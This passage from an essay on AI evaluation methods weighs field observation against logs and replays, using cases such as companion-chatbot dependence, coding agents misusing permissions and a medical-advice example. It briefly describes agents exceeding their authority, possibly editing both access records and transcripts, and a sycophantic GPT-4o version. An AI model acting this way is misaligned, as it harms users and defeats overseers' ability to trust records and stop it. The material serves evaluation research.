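Suppose a company sells a chatbot designed to act as a friend or partner. The chatbot's logs would show how long people talk to it and what they say, but not whether they have stopped seeing friends or tried to quit and failed. Someone who talks to it for two hours a night may be dependent or may just enjoy it. Replaying the logs can't help much, because after a few months both the user's messages and the relationship depend on everything the chatbot has said.

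The evaluator therefore has to follow real users. The least intrusive way is probably to send a series of short questionnaires to adults who already use the product and agree to take part, and combine their answers with their usage records. But as in Fang and colleagues' trial, a link between heavy use and loneliness wouldn't show which caused the other.

To test the cause without encouraging anyone to use the chatbot more, the developer could randomly give some consenting users a version that does less to bring them back. This version might never message users first and might suggest ending long conversations. If these users are less dependent than the other participants after six months, the removed features are probably part of the cause. The comparison wouldn't show the effect of the whole product, since everyone still has the chatbot. Reducing its use could distress someone who relies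 on it, so the evaluator needs a plan for helping participants who get worse.

The clearest warning sign is that the heaviest users stop answering the questionnaires, since the people who remain might look healthy only because those in trouble have left. If dependence is still rising when the study ends, six months was too short. A major update during the study is also a problem, because the results would then combine data from what are effectively two products.

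### Agents misuse permissions inside a developer

An agent that deletes a file may be doing its job or exceeding its authority. To tell which, a grader needs the agent's instructions and its permissions at the time, which the developer can usually supply.

Replay is a useful early check. When Williams and colleagues tried it on internal coding sessions, its estimates came close to the real misbehaviour rates. But a replay starts from sessions the developer recorded, so it can't show what agents did in any others.

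The least intrusive way to get sufficient evidence for a claim about how often misuse occurs is to compare agents' transcripts with the access records that cloud services and code repositories keep separately. An evaluator can draw a random sample of agents' actions from the access records, find the matching transcripts and check each action against the agent's permissions. This requires read-only access and someone at the developer to explain the records, but nobody has to watch employees at work. The evaluator should choose the sample, because a developer that selects transcripts by searching for signs of misuse may miss most of it, as happened at first in the Hugging Face investigation.

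Transcripts are not enough if the access records contain actions with no matching transcript, or if agents could have edited both the records and the transcripts. In either case, the evaluator needs to examine the monitoring system itself. This is also necessary if the claim is that staff would stop a misbehaving agent in time. An embedded evaluator could test that claim by staging a harmless violation and seeing whether anyone responds.

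### The case for observing in place

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that, with a few exceptions, nobody can answer a question about safety by looking at the model alone. Their main example is a phishing email, which might contain the same text as an ordinary work email, such as a request to click a link because a project deadline is urgent. The malicious part is the web page behind the link, which the model has no access to, so a model could avoid helping with phishing only by refusing to write emails. They argue that disinformation poses a similar problem, because a propagandist can ask for accurate news summaries and add misleading context afterwards.

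This is a strong argument against judging safety from a model's outputs alone, but it doesn't show that evaluators have to observe deployment. An investigator can open the link in a phishing email. Narayanan and Kapoor say that malicious use is easier to identify afterwards than to prevent within the model, because an analyst can add context to the record by looking at hundreds of queries from one account and using an actual attack as evidence of intent.

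They also focus mostly on misuse and say their argument applies less strongly to many other failures. They leave out overreliance on flawed medical or legal advice, where they think "studying models makes sense". If that means studying models is enough, Bean and colleagues' results contradict it.

Cullen (2024) replies in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the surrounding system, and that blanket statements either way don't help. This is reasonable, but deciding where to fix a problem is separate from deciding where to look for it. For example, an email filter may be the best defence against phishing even if researchers first discover in a laboratory how convincing a model's emails are.

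The condition on z provides a better argument for observation. Test results alone can't show whether z includes every difference that matters, and evaluators can leave out something they never thought of. In the review by Yu and colleagues, 170 of the 210 safety benchmarks tested only for known types of risk, and just 72 listed the risks they left out. Google's researchers learned about the poorly darkened rooms in Thai clinics by visiting them.

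Results from direct observation can also be hard to apply to other settings. A field trial in Nairobi clinics covers one network, one version of the tool and a few months. To apply its results to another country or a newer model, the evaluator needs the same kinds of assumptions as with a laboratory test. Live data can also fail to reveal a problem in the deployment being observed, as when users' ratings made a sycophantic version of GPT-4o look good.

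### The case for records and replays

The argument against direct observation is that evaluators can settle many claims with records and replays, without making users test subjects. If an agent deletes the wrong files in a sandbox, nobody loses anything, and the developer can fix the fault before release. Confirming the fault in a live trial would expose people to harm for little extra information. *From More to Better* (2026) notes that AI lets organisations simulate more changes without trying them on real users, although the conclusions depend on assumptions about how simulated responses relate to real behaviour.

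Pearl and Bareinboim's work gives this position some mathematical support. If z is complete, the evaluator can combine an experiment done elsewhere with observational data from the deployment setting instead of repeating the experiment there. For a medical chatbot, the evaluator could test volunteers on written scenarios and use records only to learn which situations are common.

The argument that evaluators can do without direct observation is strongest for harms that appear in full in the transcript or can be seen in a copy of the system. It is weaker for behaviour whose rate changes unexpectedly between models, because replay sometimes predicts these changes badly. It fails for dependence that develops over months, because no existing record contains the outcome.

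Whether a trial adds to the risk people face depends on what the developer would do without it. If the developer would otherwise hold back the model, the trial exposes people to a risk they wouldn't have faced. But if it would release the model to everyone anyway, skipping the trial doesn't protect users. They face the same risk without having agreed to a study, and nobody is measuring the harm or ready to stop. A small release with consent, follow-up and a rule for stopping would be safer. Using recorded conversations also raises ethical problems, because the people in them may not expect anyone to study what they said.

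Neither argument justifies a general rule. Requiring direct observation for every claim would waste effort on faults that a sandbox can reveal and needlessly expose some users to those faults. But an evaluator who relied entirely on records could not detect a change like the drop in checking that doubled harm in the medicines example.

A small amount of observation can test the prediction when the harm is fairly common. In that example, the evaluator expected the advice to harm 3.8% of users, but the true rate was 7.6%. Following up about 250 randomly chosen users would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, provided they all replied and could tell whether the advice had harmed them. For a harm expected to affect one user in 10,000, detecting a doubling would require following up about 100,000 users.
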